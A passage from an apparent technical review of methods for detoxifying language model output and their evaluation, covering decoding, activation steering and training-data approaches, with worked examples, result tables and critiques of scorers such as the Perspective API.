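The choice of scorer and test set can also change which control method looks best. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) re-tested 12 systems that control sentiment, topic or the inclusion of keywords. They ran every system on the same four sets of prompts and averaged three classifiers to judge sentiment and topic. For six systems, they could compare their results with the original papers' results on the same prompts. The figures are the percentages of texts with the requested property.

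| System and property | First published | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

In the re-test, five of the eight results were lower than first published. The correlation between old and new results was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, though eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate. DExperts scored about what a system would get by ignoring the requested sentiment, so its control may not have worked properly.

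In the study, GeDi's success rate on sentiment ranged from 81% to 98% depending on the classifier. The study did not cover toxicity and used no human ratings, but it is still a reason for caution about published detoxification results, because researchers also use PPLM, GeDi and DExperts to reduce toxicity and usually grade them with a single scorer.

Lorandi and Belz also compared perplexity with SLOR, which takes a text's log probability, subtracts the log probability its words would have without context, and divides by length. This avoids penalising text for using rare words. For sentiment control, the language model Falcon, prompted without examples, ranked 11th of 13 on perplexity but 5th on SLOR. However, SLOR would not correct for an unexpected tone. The hostile prompt makes the deadlines ending less probable, and the word probabilities that SLOR subtracts do not include that effect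 because they are calculated without context.

When the same researchers asked for a sentiment and a topic together, PPLM got the sentiment right in 60% of texts and the topic in 87%, an average of 73%, but both in only 52%. Separate averages for toxicity and relevance likewise don't show how many texts are both civil and relevant. In the earlier toy case, 45% of the original model's continuations were civil and 70% were on the subject, but only 20% were both.

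### The end of the Perspective API

Toxicity results from different years were hard to compare even before Jigsaw set 31 December 2026 as the closing date for its Perspective API. Jigsaw retrained the scorer from time to time without giving users a fixed version to cite. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and others rescored RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark. A method could therefore look safer than an older one just because its developers had tested it later.

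After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check old scores or score new text in the same way. Jigsaw has said it will not directly help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can compare a new scorer with the old one on the same texts. The archive cannot provide scores for a new model's output, so researchers who want to compare that model with an older one will need the older model's output in order to score both with the same tool. Surana and colleagues kept the continuations and raw API responses from their replication, so researchers can rescore their results.

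Hartmann and colleagues argue that no existing classifier is an adequate replacement, because none has both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it validly measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data released by Jigsaw and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of intent. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

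### Rating the subject separately from the tone

A better test of the conflict would ask people whether a continuation fits its prompt's subject and meaning, regardless of how polite it is. Xu and colleagues came close by asking about topicality and style separately. Welbl and colleagues combined the two in one question, so a rater could have marked down the ending about deadlines for dropping the prompt's contempt.

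Researchers could have one group of people rate relevance and another rate toxicity, so that abusive wording is less likely to affect how they judge relevance. They should start with the unmodified model's continuations of toxic prompts. If a smaller share of its civil continuations than of its toxic ones are on the subject, the difference between those shares, multiplied by the fraction of continuations that are toxic (1 − Z), is how much relevance would fall even under an ideal ban. Any further loss in a detoxified model would be due to the detoxification method.

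Such a test does not need to be very large. With 300 continuations from each of two models and about 70% of them on topic, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 7 percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to detect the 26-point drop in the toy case, but not a drop of 1 or 2 points.

Human ratings also contain errors. In Welbl and colleagues' study, agreement between raters on toxicity was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues note that crowdworkers who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic, so raters need to be familiar with the dialect of the prompts.

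## Experiments that steer the output while it is generated

Researchers can directly test the conflict between following a prompt and avoiding toxic output by running one model twice on the same prompts, once unaltered and once with a method that steers it away from toxic text. Decoding methods suit this experiment because they leave the trained model unchanged.

### Changing the odds of the next word

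A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. A decoding method adds a correction to each logit before the program draws the next token. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies its exponential by about 2.7.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, took the correction from two further models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. Both read the same text as the original model. If the three models give a token the logits z, z⁺ and z⁻, its new logit is

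z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

This makes the token's new probability proportional to p × (p⁺/p⁻)^α, where p, p⁺ and p⁻ are the three models' probabilities and α is the control strength.

GeDi, a method from 2020, uses a single class-conditional model, which predicts the next token in two ways, as if the text were toxic and as if it were not. The ratio of the two predictions, r = p⁺/p⁻, is a Bayes factor, the amount by which seeing the token should shift the odds that the text is non-toxic. If π is the probability that the text was non-toxic before the token, Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards as

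d = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

GeDi makes the token's new probability proportional to p × d^ω, where ω is the control strength.

Suppose the text so far is "Our new manager is so useless that the" and only three words can follow. With invented figures and π = 0.5, the two methods give these probabilities in per cent:

| Next word | Original | Ratio r | DExperts, α = 1 | DExperts, α = 2 | GeDi, ω = 1 | GeDi, ω = 2 |
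|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 60 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 1.1 | 22.8 | 5.3 |
| team | 38 | 0.8 | 68.5 | 42.7 | 70.5 | 80.9 |
| museum | 2 | 4 | 18.0 | 56.2 | 6.7 | 13.8 |

At α = 1, DExperts mostly replaces the insult with "team", which stays on topic. At α = 2, the insult almost disappears, but "museum" becomes the most likely word. People often mention their team in angry comments about work and seldom mention museums, so the ratio is 5 times as high for "museum" as for "team", and doubling α squares that factor to 25.

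GeDi changes the example less because d can never exceed 1. In practice, though, researchers set ω much higher. *GTA* (Kim and Cho, 2023) used 15 and 30. At 15, a difference in d as small as 0.95 for "team" and 0.99 for "museum" nearly doubles the odds of "museum" relative to "team". GeDi's formula also has a stronger effect when the text already looks toxic. At ω = 1, it favours "museum" over "team" by a factor of only 1.05 if π is 0.95, but by 4.3 if π is 0.05. If the prompt counts towards π, a hostile prompt therefore increases the pressure to change the subject.

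To guard against such drift, Liu and colleagues keep only the original model's most likely tokens, those that together make up 90% of the probability, before applying the correction. In the example, this removes "museum", and "team" then has a 98% probability at α = 2. The safeguard doesn't help when an irrelevant word was already fairly likely. Both methods also work one token at a time, so they only approximate the ideal detoxified model.

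### Early tests on GPT-2

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues compared three simpler methods on GPT-2: their word filter, vocabulary shifting and PPLM. Vocabulary shifting learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic and non-toxic text, then raises the logits of the non-toxic tokens by a fixed amount, whatever the context. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to find a small change in the model's internal activity that would make the text look less toxic, and applies it before predicting the next token. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

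| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The word filter achieved little, which suggests that much of the toxicity did not depend on the listed words. PPLM's improvement is smaller than the large one shown in the table, because Gehman and colleagues could generate only 10 continuations per prompt for it, compared with 25 for the others. If all toxic prompts were equally likely to produce toxic output, GPT-2 alone would have a toxicity probability of 0.57 over 10 continuations. The true figure is probably higher because prompts differ.

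Liu and colleagues later tested PPLM with the full 25 continuations per prompt, using a larger GPT-2 and non-toxic prompts. The toxicity probability was 0.518 with PPLM and 0.520 without it. In the same test, GeDi reduced it to 0.217 and DExperts to 0.128. Average perplexity rose from 25 to 60 with GeDi and to 32 with DExperts.

Human raters saw a much smaller benefit. When they compared single continuations, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. A small difference is expected because most continuations of non-toxic prompts are non-toxic anyway.

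### Test prompts that avoid the conflict

Liu and colleagues chose 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RTP because they were interested in users who receive harmful text unexpectedly. *DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) used the same set-up. Many other detoxification papers also test only on RTP's non-toxic prompts, where following the prompt conflicts least with avoiding toxic output.

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.52 in this test implies that only about 3% of individual continuations were toxic, or somewhat more if the risk varied between prompts. A perfect ban on toxic text could therefore change the share of on-subject text by only a few percentage points, so any larger loss comes from the method.

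The sentiment experiments in the same papers show that the choice of prompts can greatly affect the results. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive text after neutral prompts and after prompts that almost always led to negative text. With DExperts, 94% of continuations were positive after the neutral prompts but only 36% after the negative ones. With GeDi, the figures were 86% and 27%. Zhang and Song reported 95% and 65% for DisCup. If these researchers had used only neutral prompts, as they in effect did for toxicity, sentiment control would have looked almost solved.

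DisCup differs somewhat from the other methods in that it places about ten trained artificial tokens before the prompt. Zhang and Song trained these tokens using a classifier that marked which of the model's own likely next tokens to encourage or discourage. On the non-toxic prompts, DisCup's average toxicity score was 0.064, compared with 0.086 for DExperts, and its perplexity was also lower. The toxicity test did not include human ratings of relevance.

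The DisCup paper compares its method with ordinary prompt tuning, which trains prompt tokens to imitate example texts. After prompt tuning on film reviews to control sentiment, 57% to 70% of the generated texts contained words typical of those reviews, even though the prompts covered many subjects. With DisCup, the share was about 3%. A method can thus lose relevance to the prompt by picking up the subject of its training examples along with the property it was meant to learn.

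### Human ratings on the most toxic prompts

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, tested a method where the conflict should be strongest, on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in RTP. PREADD needs no second model. It runs the same model with and without an added first sentence announcing that the text contains stereotypes, threats, sexual content or profanity. The new probability of a token is proportional to

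p(x | prompt) × [p(x | announcement, prompt) / p(x | prompt)]^α

Setting α to 1 has the same effect as including the announcement. Pei and colleagues set α to −1, so a word that the announcement would make twice as likely becomes half as likely before rescaling.

Human raters judged 400 continuations from the base model OPT-6.7B and 400 from the same model with PREADD:

| Judged to be | Base model (%) | With PREADD (%) |
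|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| Relevant | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| Fluent | 61.5 | 56.5 |

With samples of this size, the margin of error for a difference is about 7 percentage points. The fall in toxicity is well above that, but the rise in relevance and the fall in fluency could both be due to chance.

The relevance result still suggests that civil text was probably not much less relevant than toxic text on these prompts. In the earlier toy case, 91% of toxic continuations were on the subject, but only 44% of civil ones were. If the gap were that large here and PREADD did no more than shift 12% of the output from toxic to civil, relevance should have dropped by about 6 points. Measured relevance instead rose by 4.5 points, which makes such a drop unlikely.

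Semantic similarity gave the opposite impression, falling from 0.272 to 0.253. Pei and colleagues also tried simply telling the model not to write toxic text, but this raised the average toxicity score from 0.375 to 0.441 and increased similarity to 0.282. Both changes in similarity fit the earlier criticism that scoring similarity to a hostile prompt favors hostile output.

In one example from Pei and colleagues, the prompt swears at a clothing shop and everyone who bought a certain ugly jacket. The base model goes on swearing about being laughed at for wearing it. With PREADD, the text complains about people reselling the jacket at absurd prices, which shows that a civil continuation can stay on the subject. But PREADD left 44% of the output toxic, and stronger control is risky. They found that values of α beyond about 2.5 in either direction tended to produce nonsense.

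### Steering only when the text turns toxic

Kim and Cho attribute much of the lost relevance to correcting the output at every step, whether or not the text is about to become toxic. A decoding method that lowers the probability of "stupid" may also lower that of "bad" and raise that of "good", because its training examples label whole comments as toxic. Their remedy, gated toxicity avoidance, uses a classifier to check the text with the proposed token added. If the estimated probability of toxicity is above a threshold (they use 0.5%), the decoding method acts on that token. Otherwise, the model keeps its original probabilities.

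GPT-2 wrote texts on 13 requested topics, including emotions, restaurant reviews and news. People then judged whether each text from the larger of two versions matched its topic and whether it was toxic.

| Method | On the requested topic (%) | Toxic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 76.2 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 65.8 | 1.2 |
| GeDi with gate | 75.8 | 1.2 |
| DisCup | 70.8 | 1.5 |
| DisCup with gate | 76.5 | 2.7 |

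The gate restored almost all the relevance that GeDi had lost, without making its output more toxic. With DisCup, it restored relevance but also made the output more toxic. Gating also saved time. With a smaller GPT-2, DExperts took 960 seconds to generate 100 texts without the gate and 210 seconds with it, while GPT-2 alone took 99 seconds.

Anger was the hardest topic. In the tests with the smaller model, 13% of GPT-2's angry texts were toxic, compared with about 2% across all topics. GeDi often removed the anger along with the insults. When asked for an angry message, GeDi produced "i feel i am not a saint".

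These requests named a topic, and most did not invite abuse, so the gate stayed closed most of the time and the output remained close to GPT-2's own. After a hostile prompt, a classifier that reads both the prompt and the continuation might keep the gate open throughout, and the method would then act on every token as before.

### Looking ahead to the finished sentence

The exact correction for a token is the probability that the finished continuation will be civil if the model uses that token now. Calculating it would mean checking every possible continuation, so Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) estimate it in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*. For each likely next token, a fast auxiliary model drafts the rest of the text and a toxicity classifier scores the draft. The classifier's gradient shows how small changes in the text would affect the score, and the method uses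 it to estimate the average score of similar drafts. It then multiplies the token's probability by that estimate.

The experiment used Llama-3.2 with 1 billion parameters and generated ten continuations for each of 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic prompts from RTP. For toxic prompts, the new method reduced the toxicity probability from 64.5% to 0%. Best-of-n, which generates several continuations and returns the one with the best classifier score, reduced it to 4.5%. Perplexity over all the prompts was 12.2 for the unsteered model, 14.9 for the new method and 15.5 for best-of-n.

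The same classifier steered and scored the text, so the 0% shows only that the method satisfied that classifier. Perplexity is also a weak test of quality here. Beam search, which favours the most probable wording, lowered perplexity to 8.0, but Ahmed and colleagues found the output repetitive.

They also steered the model towards toxic text. This worked after 88% of the non-toxic prompts and nearly all the toxic ones, but perplexity rose to 23.9, much higher than when they steered towards civil text. Toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts are rare, so the larger rise fits the theory that steering a model towards rarer text requires a larger change in its output distribution.

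### Steering the model's internal activity

Activation steering changes the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, before the model converts it into logits. The usual steering vector works like the persona vectors described earlier, but points from toxic text towards non-toxic text.

In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (February 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues removed toxic directions instead. They had each model continue 2,000 toxic prompts, then masked one token at a time to find which tokens made the continuations toxic. They used the gradients for those tokens to identify a subspace, a small set of directions in the hidden state that most affected the probability of toxic tokens. During generation, they subtracted part of the hidden state's component in that subspace. For example, if a hidden state were (3, 4) and the toxic direction were the second number, subtracting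 half of that component would leave (3, 2).

They measured the average toxicity of continuations of RTP's most challenging prompts on a scale of 0 to 100, and perplexity on ordinary text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Toxicity, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.4 → 31.4 | 7.7 → 9.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 39.3 → 25.9 | 9.0 → 12.2 |
| GPT-J-6B | 50.9 → 36.2 | 13.4 → 15.3 |
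| GPT-2 Medium | 54.3 → 53.9 | 30.0 → 30.2 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the method reduces toxicity without increasing perplexity, but in their results perplexity rose by 15% to 36% for the three models on which the method worked. Accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed. On Mistral-7B, a version that acts only when a classifier predicts toxicity had lower toxicity (28.6) and lower perplexity (8.6) than the original method.

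Their examples suggest that steering can still make the output less relevant to the prompt. Given a prompt about starting to think that a woman is "full", the unsteered Mistral-7B adds an obscenity, while the steered model writes about experts who insist that the economy is recovering. The steered continuation is civil and readable, but it is no longer about the woman.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, September 2026) makes steering more selective. Two other methods, CAST and DSAS, already decide at each token whether or how strongly to steer, but they add the whole steering vector. GAPS also chooses which numbers in the hidden state to change. It is limited to those whose values reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text. For each of these, it compares the current value with two bell curves, one fitted to toxic examples and one to non-toxic examples, and changes the number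 only if the toxic curve is the better match.

The researchers generated ten continuations for each of 500 toxic prompts. To compare methods, they set each one to the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity on Wikipedia within 5% of the original and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, within 3%. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS combined. On Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters, the shares were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%.

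Fereidouni and colleagues chose one of GAPS's thresholds using the same Gemma test that produced the 0.48% figure. This probably made little difference, since every threshold they tried gave between 0.40% and 0.70%. A more serious limitation is that the tests on Wikipedia text and exam questions measure only damage to unrelated abilities. A gate that stays closed on such text will do well even if it makes the model change the subject after every hostile prompt.

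Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested selective steering on much larger chat models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026). They studied honesty and compassion rather than toxicity, but the compassion test is similar in structure. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to be dismissive towards people in distress, then tested whether steering could make it compassionate despite that instruction.

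Uniform steering and two selective methods raised Llama's compassion score to between 71 and 78 out of 100, while coherence stayed between about 87 and 95. But over ten-turn conversations, uniform steering made responses less coherent and more repetitive. It also harmed general abilities the most. The selective methods change only tokens whose hidden state falls on the wrong side of a boundary. When they steered Llama towards honesty, tokens in neutral text often fell on the wrong side too, and one of the selective methods also harmed general abilities.

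Coherence in this study means fluency, structure and grammar, so a well-written reply could score highly even if it answered a different question. Herbster and colleagues also measured how similar the steered replies were to those the model gave under a benign system prompt. If toxicity researchers compared a continuation with a civil, relevant reference in this way, they would avoid rewarding it for sharing the prompt's hostility.

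### A better curve or another point on the same one

Increasing the strength of any steering method reduces toxicity but usually also reduces output quality. A new method that produces less toxicity but loses more quality than an old one may therefore be no better than the old one at a stronger setting. To show an improvement, researchers must find less toxicity at the same quality loss, or less quality loss at the same toxicity.

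By this standard, some of the newer results are real improvements. Kim and Cho's gate raised GeDi's topic accuracy by 10 points without changing its toxicity. With DisCup, the gate raised both accuracy and toxicity, so it may only have moved DisCup along the same curve. On Mistral-7B, Singh and colleagues' basic method had lower toxicity than an earlier method called DETOX (31.4 against 34.8) but higher perplexity (9.2 against 8.9), so those figures don't show which has the better curve. Their gated version had lower toxicity and lower perplexity than DETOX. Fereidouni and colleagues provide the best evidence because they varied the steering strength and compared whole curves. With GAPS, perplexity at a given level of toxicity was equal or lower for both models.

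Selective methods have reduced the damage that steering does to already harmless text. It is less clear that they keep the output more relevant when the prompt is hostile. PREADD's human ratings are the most direct evidence on this, but they cover only one model at one control strength.

A decisive experiment would run old and new methods on the same toxic prompts at several steering strengths. People would rate relevance separately, and a scorer not used for steering would measure toxicity. The experiment should also include rejection sampling as the ideal. This takes little compute for a model like Gemma-3, which would need about 1.07 tries on average if all the prompts were equally risky.

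If steering and rejection sampling produced equally relevant text at the same toxicity, gentler steering could not make the text any more relevant, and designers would have to select for relevance as well as low toxicity.

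## Experiments that change the training data or objective

If a base model learned from its training text to follow hostile prompts, different text or a different loss should change which continuations are likely. Training changes the model's probabilities directly, whereas steering has to counteract them at every token. The finished model therefore runs at normal speed and needs no separate classifier. But any damage from training affects every prompt, including harmless ones.

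### Further training on civil text

In the simplest experiment, Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining the small GPT-2 on web documents with low toxicity scores, a technique called domain-adaptive pretraining. The toxicity probability fell from 0.88 to 0.59 after toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.23 after non-toxic ones. Training on toxic documents instead raised the probabilities to 0.96 and 0.77. They also tried marking each training document as toxic or non-toxic and putting the non-toxic marker before every prompt, but this only lowered the toxicity probability after toxic prompts to 0.84.

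Welbl and colleagues removed toxic documents from the training data. Their strictest filtering threshold, with no output filter, reduced the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.41 after toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.17 after non-toxic ones.

Both methods made the model's output less toxic overall but did little to weaken its response to the prompt. The table converts the toxicity probabilities into the share of individual continuations that would be toxic if all prompts in a group carried the same risk.

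| Model | Toxic share after toxic prompts (%) | Toxic share after non-toxic prompts (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-2, further training on civil text | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| C4 model | 7.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| C4 model, strictest filter | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

By this approximate measure, toxic prompts remain about three times as risky as non-toxic ones.

About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text are toxic, compared with 0.6% in C4. Without a prompt, the toxicity probability was 0.33 for untreated GPT-2 and 0.16 for the untreated model trained on C4, but after toxic prompts the two probabilities were almost identical. The C4 model is much larger, which may have offset some of the benefit of cleaner data.

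### Why a model trained on civil text can still turn hostile

The earlier example of hostile and civil writers shows how this can happen. In that example, 5% of writers were hostile. Hostile writers continued toxically 60% of the time, compared with 2% for civil writers. If an opening is so abusive that a hostile writer would produce it with probability 0.05 and a civil writer with probability only 0.00001, the chance of a toxic continuation is 0.60.

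Suppose a filter removes nine-tenths of the hostile writers, so that they make up about 0.5% of the total. Without a prompt, the chance of toxic text falls from 0.049 to 0.023. After the abusive opening, it falls only from 0.60 to 0.58, because hostile writers still write about 96% of such openings.

Even a filter that removed all abuse from the training text would not guarantee civil output. The loss depends only on contexts that occur in the filtered text, so the model could finish an abusive sentence in any way without raising its loss. Its output would depend on patterns it had learned from the remaining text, and some of these patterns could favour hostility. For example, the model might copy insults from the prompt, or match an abusive tone as it would match a formal one.

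Filters used in practice also miss some hostile text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides them into lists of web addresses, lists of banned words, and classifiers. Blocking web addresses may remove much pornography, but it doesn't directly target other offensive text. Aggressive filters can also discard good documents.

The comparison between GPT-2 and the C4 model is better evidence that a toxic prompt can produce toxic output despite civil training text than CTRL's Wikipedia setting, which Gehman and colleagues cite for this claim. They describe the setting as trained on "just Wikipedia" and found it almost as toxic as the other models after toxic prompts. But the setting is only a code placed before the prompt, and CTRL itself was trained on more than Wikipedia.

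Weakening the link between the tone of a prompt and the tone of its continuation requires training examples that open with hostility and end civilly, which can come from sources such as counter-speech.

### Rewarding civil continuations

A model can also generate such examples itself. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue a set of training prompts and scored the continuations for toxicity with the Perspective API. They sorted the continuations by score into five equal groups and gave each group its own reward token, which they placed before the prompt. GPT-2 then learned to predict each continuation from its prompt and reward token. In the next round, it wrote new continuations from prompts that began with the least toxic group's token, and these were added to the pool. After training, the same token goes before every prompt.

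The reward tokens resemble the markers that had little effect in Gehman and colleagues' experiments. However, the reward tokens label the model's own continuations, and each round can produce more civil continuations for the model to learn from.

Quark also penalises divergence from the original model, as in the KL-regularised training described earlier, but swaps the two models in the KL term. The penalty, KL(original ‖ new), grows without limit as the new model's probability for a token approaches zero, if the original model gives that token a nonzero probability. Quark can therefore make toxic text very rare but not impossible.

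Quark reduced the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035 on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts that Liu and colleagues used, while perplexity rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 0.044 with a perplexity of 14.3. The Quark paper lists a perplexity of 32 for DExperts, taken from Liu and colleagues. They reported 25 for unmodified GPT-2, not 11.3, so the DExperts and Quark perplexities are probably not comparable.

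People then compared pairs of texts. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons in which they favoured Quark, then the percentage in which they favoured the alternative.

| Alternative | Less toxic | More topical | More fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 21 / 7 | 22 / 14 | 26 / 19 |
| GeDi | 15 / 6 | 21 / 13 | 29 / 15 |
| DExperts | 14 / 10 | 18 / 18 | 26 / 21 |
| Further training on civil text | 12 / 12 | 20 / 16 | 23 / 18 |
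| PPO | 12 / 12 | 22 / 14 | 28 / 18 |

"Topical" meant natural, relevant and logical. The paper reports that Quark beat every alternative on all three questions, but its table includes three ties. The table gives no sign that Quark avoided toxicity by changing the subject.

This test did not include toxic prompts, but the training must have, because Quark trained on 85,000 prompts from RTP, which contains only 77,272 non-toxic ones. The sentiment experiment is a partial substitute because it included prompts that conflicted with the desired output. After negative prompts, 47% of Quark's continuations were positive, compared with none of GPT-2's. After neutral prompts, 95% of Quark's continuations were positive. People found Quark's positive text more topical than GPT-2's in 32% of comparisons and less topical in 7%, but the paper does not separate these ratings by type of prompt.

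### Suppressing the tokens behind toxic output

*IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) searched the training text for the parts that make a model toxic, rather than scoring the model's output. It used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an output would change if a training example counted slightly more. The calculation compares the direction in which the example moves the model's parameters with the direction that would make the output more probable. The example has a high influence if the two directions line up after a correction for the curvature of the loss.

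Deleting the most influential documents, up to 10% of Pythia-160M's training examples, reduced toxicity by only 10% at most. Deleting half of the examples reduced it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%.

Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens. They subtracted each token's influence on civil output from its influence on toxic output, because common words such as "the" influence both. They then flagged up to 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the most influential ones, and penalised them instead of deleting them. For a flagged token with probability p, the usual loss term −log p becomes +log p. If "idiot" is flagged in a training text, IF-Guide makes the word less probable in that context, whereas deletion would only stop training from making it more probable.

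The penalty reduces the weight of words that are only sometimes toxic. Suppose a word accounts for a share q of the next words in some context, and a fraction f of those occurrences are flagged. Training raises the word's probability on unflagged occurrences and lowers it on flagged ones, which leaves a net weight of q(1 − 2f). A word flagged 30% of the time keeps 40% of its weight, while a word flagged more than half the time is pushed towards a probability of zero. As a result, the model no longer matches its training text, so its ordinary loss must increase somewhat.

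The models were trained from scratch with four passes over a billion tokens of web text. These results are for Pythia-1B on RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), scored with Detoxify. They include DPO, a form of preference alignment, for comparison.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.34 | 18.7 | 50.9 |
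| Toxic documents removed | 0.51 | 0.20 | 18.6 | 49.1 |
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 19.1 | 54.4 |
| IF-Guide | 0.10 | 0.03 | 22.2 | 46.4 |

By the same conversion as before, IF-Guide cut the share of toxic outputs after toxic prompts from 7.3% to 0.4%. Toxic prompts were still 3.6 times as likely as non-toxic ones to produce toxic output, compared with 4.5 times in the original model.

Perplexity rose by 4% for Pythia-160M but by 29% for Llama-3.2-1B, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training text. When they applied the same loss to already trained models, overall toxicity probability fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. Both quality tests used non-toxic text, and neither measured whether continuations of toxic prompts stayed relevant.

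They conclude that the new models do not contain toxic representations. But in one test, changing the final layer's activity along a single direction raised the IF-Guide model's toxicity probability to 1. The model could evidently still produce toxic text, though it was very unlikely to do so by default.

### Synthetic and rewritten training text

IF-Guide needs access to a model's training text, which outsiders often lack. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, created a small set of texts that can detoxify many models. They trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech, then sampled text that the original model found much more probable than the toxic copy did. Each text x has the score

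s(x) = log p(x; original) − log p(x; toxic copy)

If the toxic copy's weights differ from the original's by τ, this score is approximately −τ · ∇log p(x), where the gradient ∇log p(x) is the direction in which training on x moves the weights. Training on high-scoring text therefore moves a model away from the toxic copy. To keep the samples readable, the method excludes tokens to which the original model assigns low probability.

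Text can have this effect without looking much more civil than ordinary text. UniDetox's samples had an average toxicity score of 0.003, compared with 0.008 for ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL. Yet for prompts about disabilities, which the hate speech examples didn't cover, training on UniDetox's samples reduced OPT-6.7B's toxicity probability from 0.82 to 0.17, while training on the ordinary samples reduced it to 0.59.

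*Detoxification for LLM*, published in April 2026, presents a pipeline called HSPD that rewrites toxic text while trying to keep its meaning. The pipeline prompts a language model to rewrite each text. At every step, it compares the language model's probabilities with those of a small model trained on toxic text and lowers the scores of tokens that the small model favours. It lowers more scores, and by larger amounts, when the two models' probabilities differ more. It samples 18 versions at different levels of randomness, then picks the one with the highest average of civility and semantic similarity to the original text.

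The aim is to clean pretraining data, but the experiment only trained finished models further on 640 rewritten texts. This table gives results on ToxiGen prompts for the untreated model, UniDetox and HSPD, in that order. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 / 0.42 / 0.18 | 17.5 / 11.3 / 21.5 | 31.8 / 31.6 / 30.8 |
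| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 / 0.26 / 0.16 | 16.7 / 10.9 / 22.9 | 34.1 / 30.6 / 32.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 / 0.31 / 0.13 | 10.7 / 10.7 / 25.0 | 39.3 / 34.7 / 35.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 / 0.28 / 0.16 | 7.5 / 7.0 / 18.4 | 40.9 / 38.7 / 38.6 |

HSPD produced the least toxic output but more than doubled perplexity for two of the four models. UniDetox often lowered perplexity, but probably because its text was more predictable, since it also contained fewer distinct words. UniDetox's effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In the original paper, LLaMA2-7B's toxicity probability fell from 0.58 to 0.29 at the higher of two rates, but only to 0.55 at the lower one.

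Neither paper measured whether continuations were relevant to their prompts. HSPD's similarity score only compares the original training text with its rewrite, and it can miss a reversal of meaning. One rewrite turned a furious complaint about foreigners into "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on." Another replaced an antisemitic slur but kept the claim that Jews had taken control.

After training on HSPD's rewritten text, the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that were empty or very short rose from 4.6% to 9.1%. Shorter output has less room for toxicity but is not more relevant. The published examples are mostly on topic, though. One prompt is an insistent claim that certain women are gay and should admit it. A continuation of it is civil and relevant, and adds "according to this perspective", which puts some distance between the text and the claim.

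Rewriting training texts can teach a model to discuss a contentious subject politely. But if the opening of each text is civil too, the model is given no examples of civil replies to hostility. Keeping the hostile opening and rewriting only the ending would provide those examples.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

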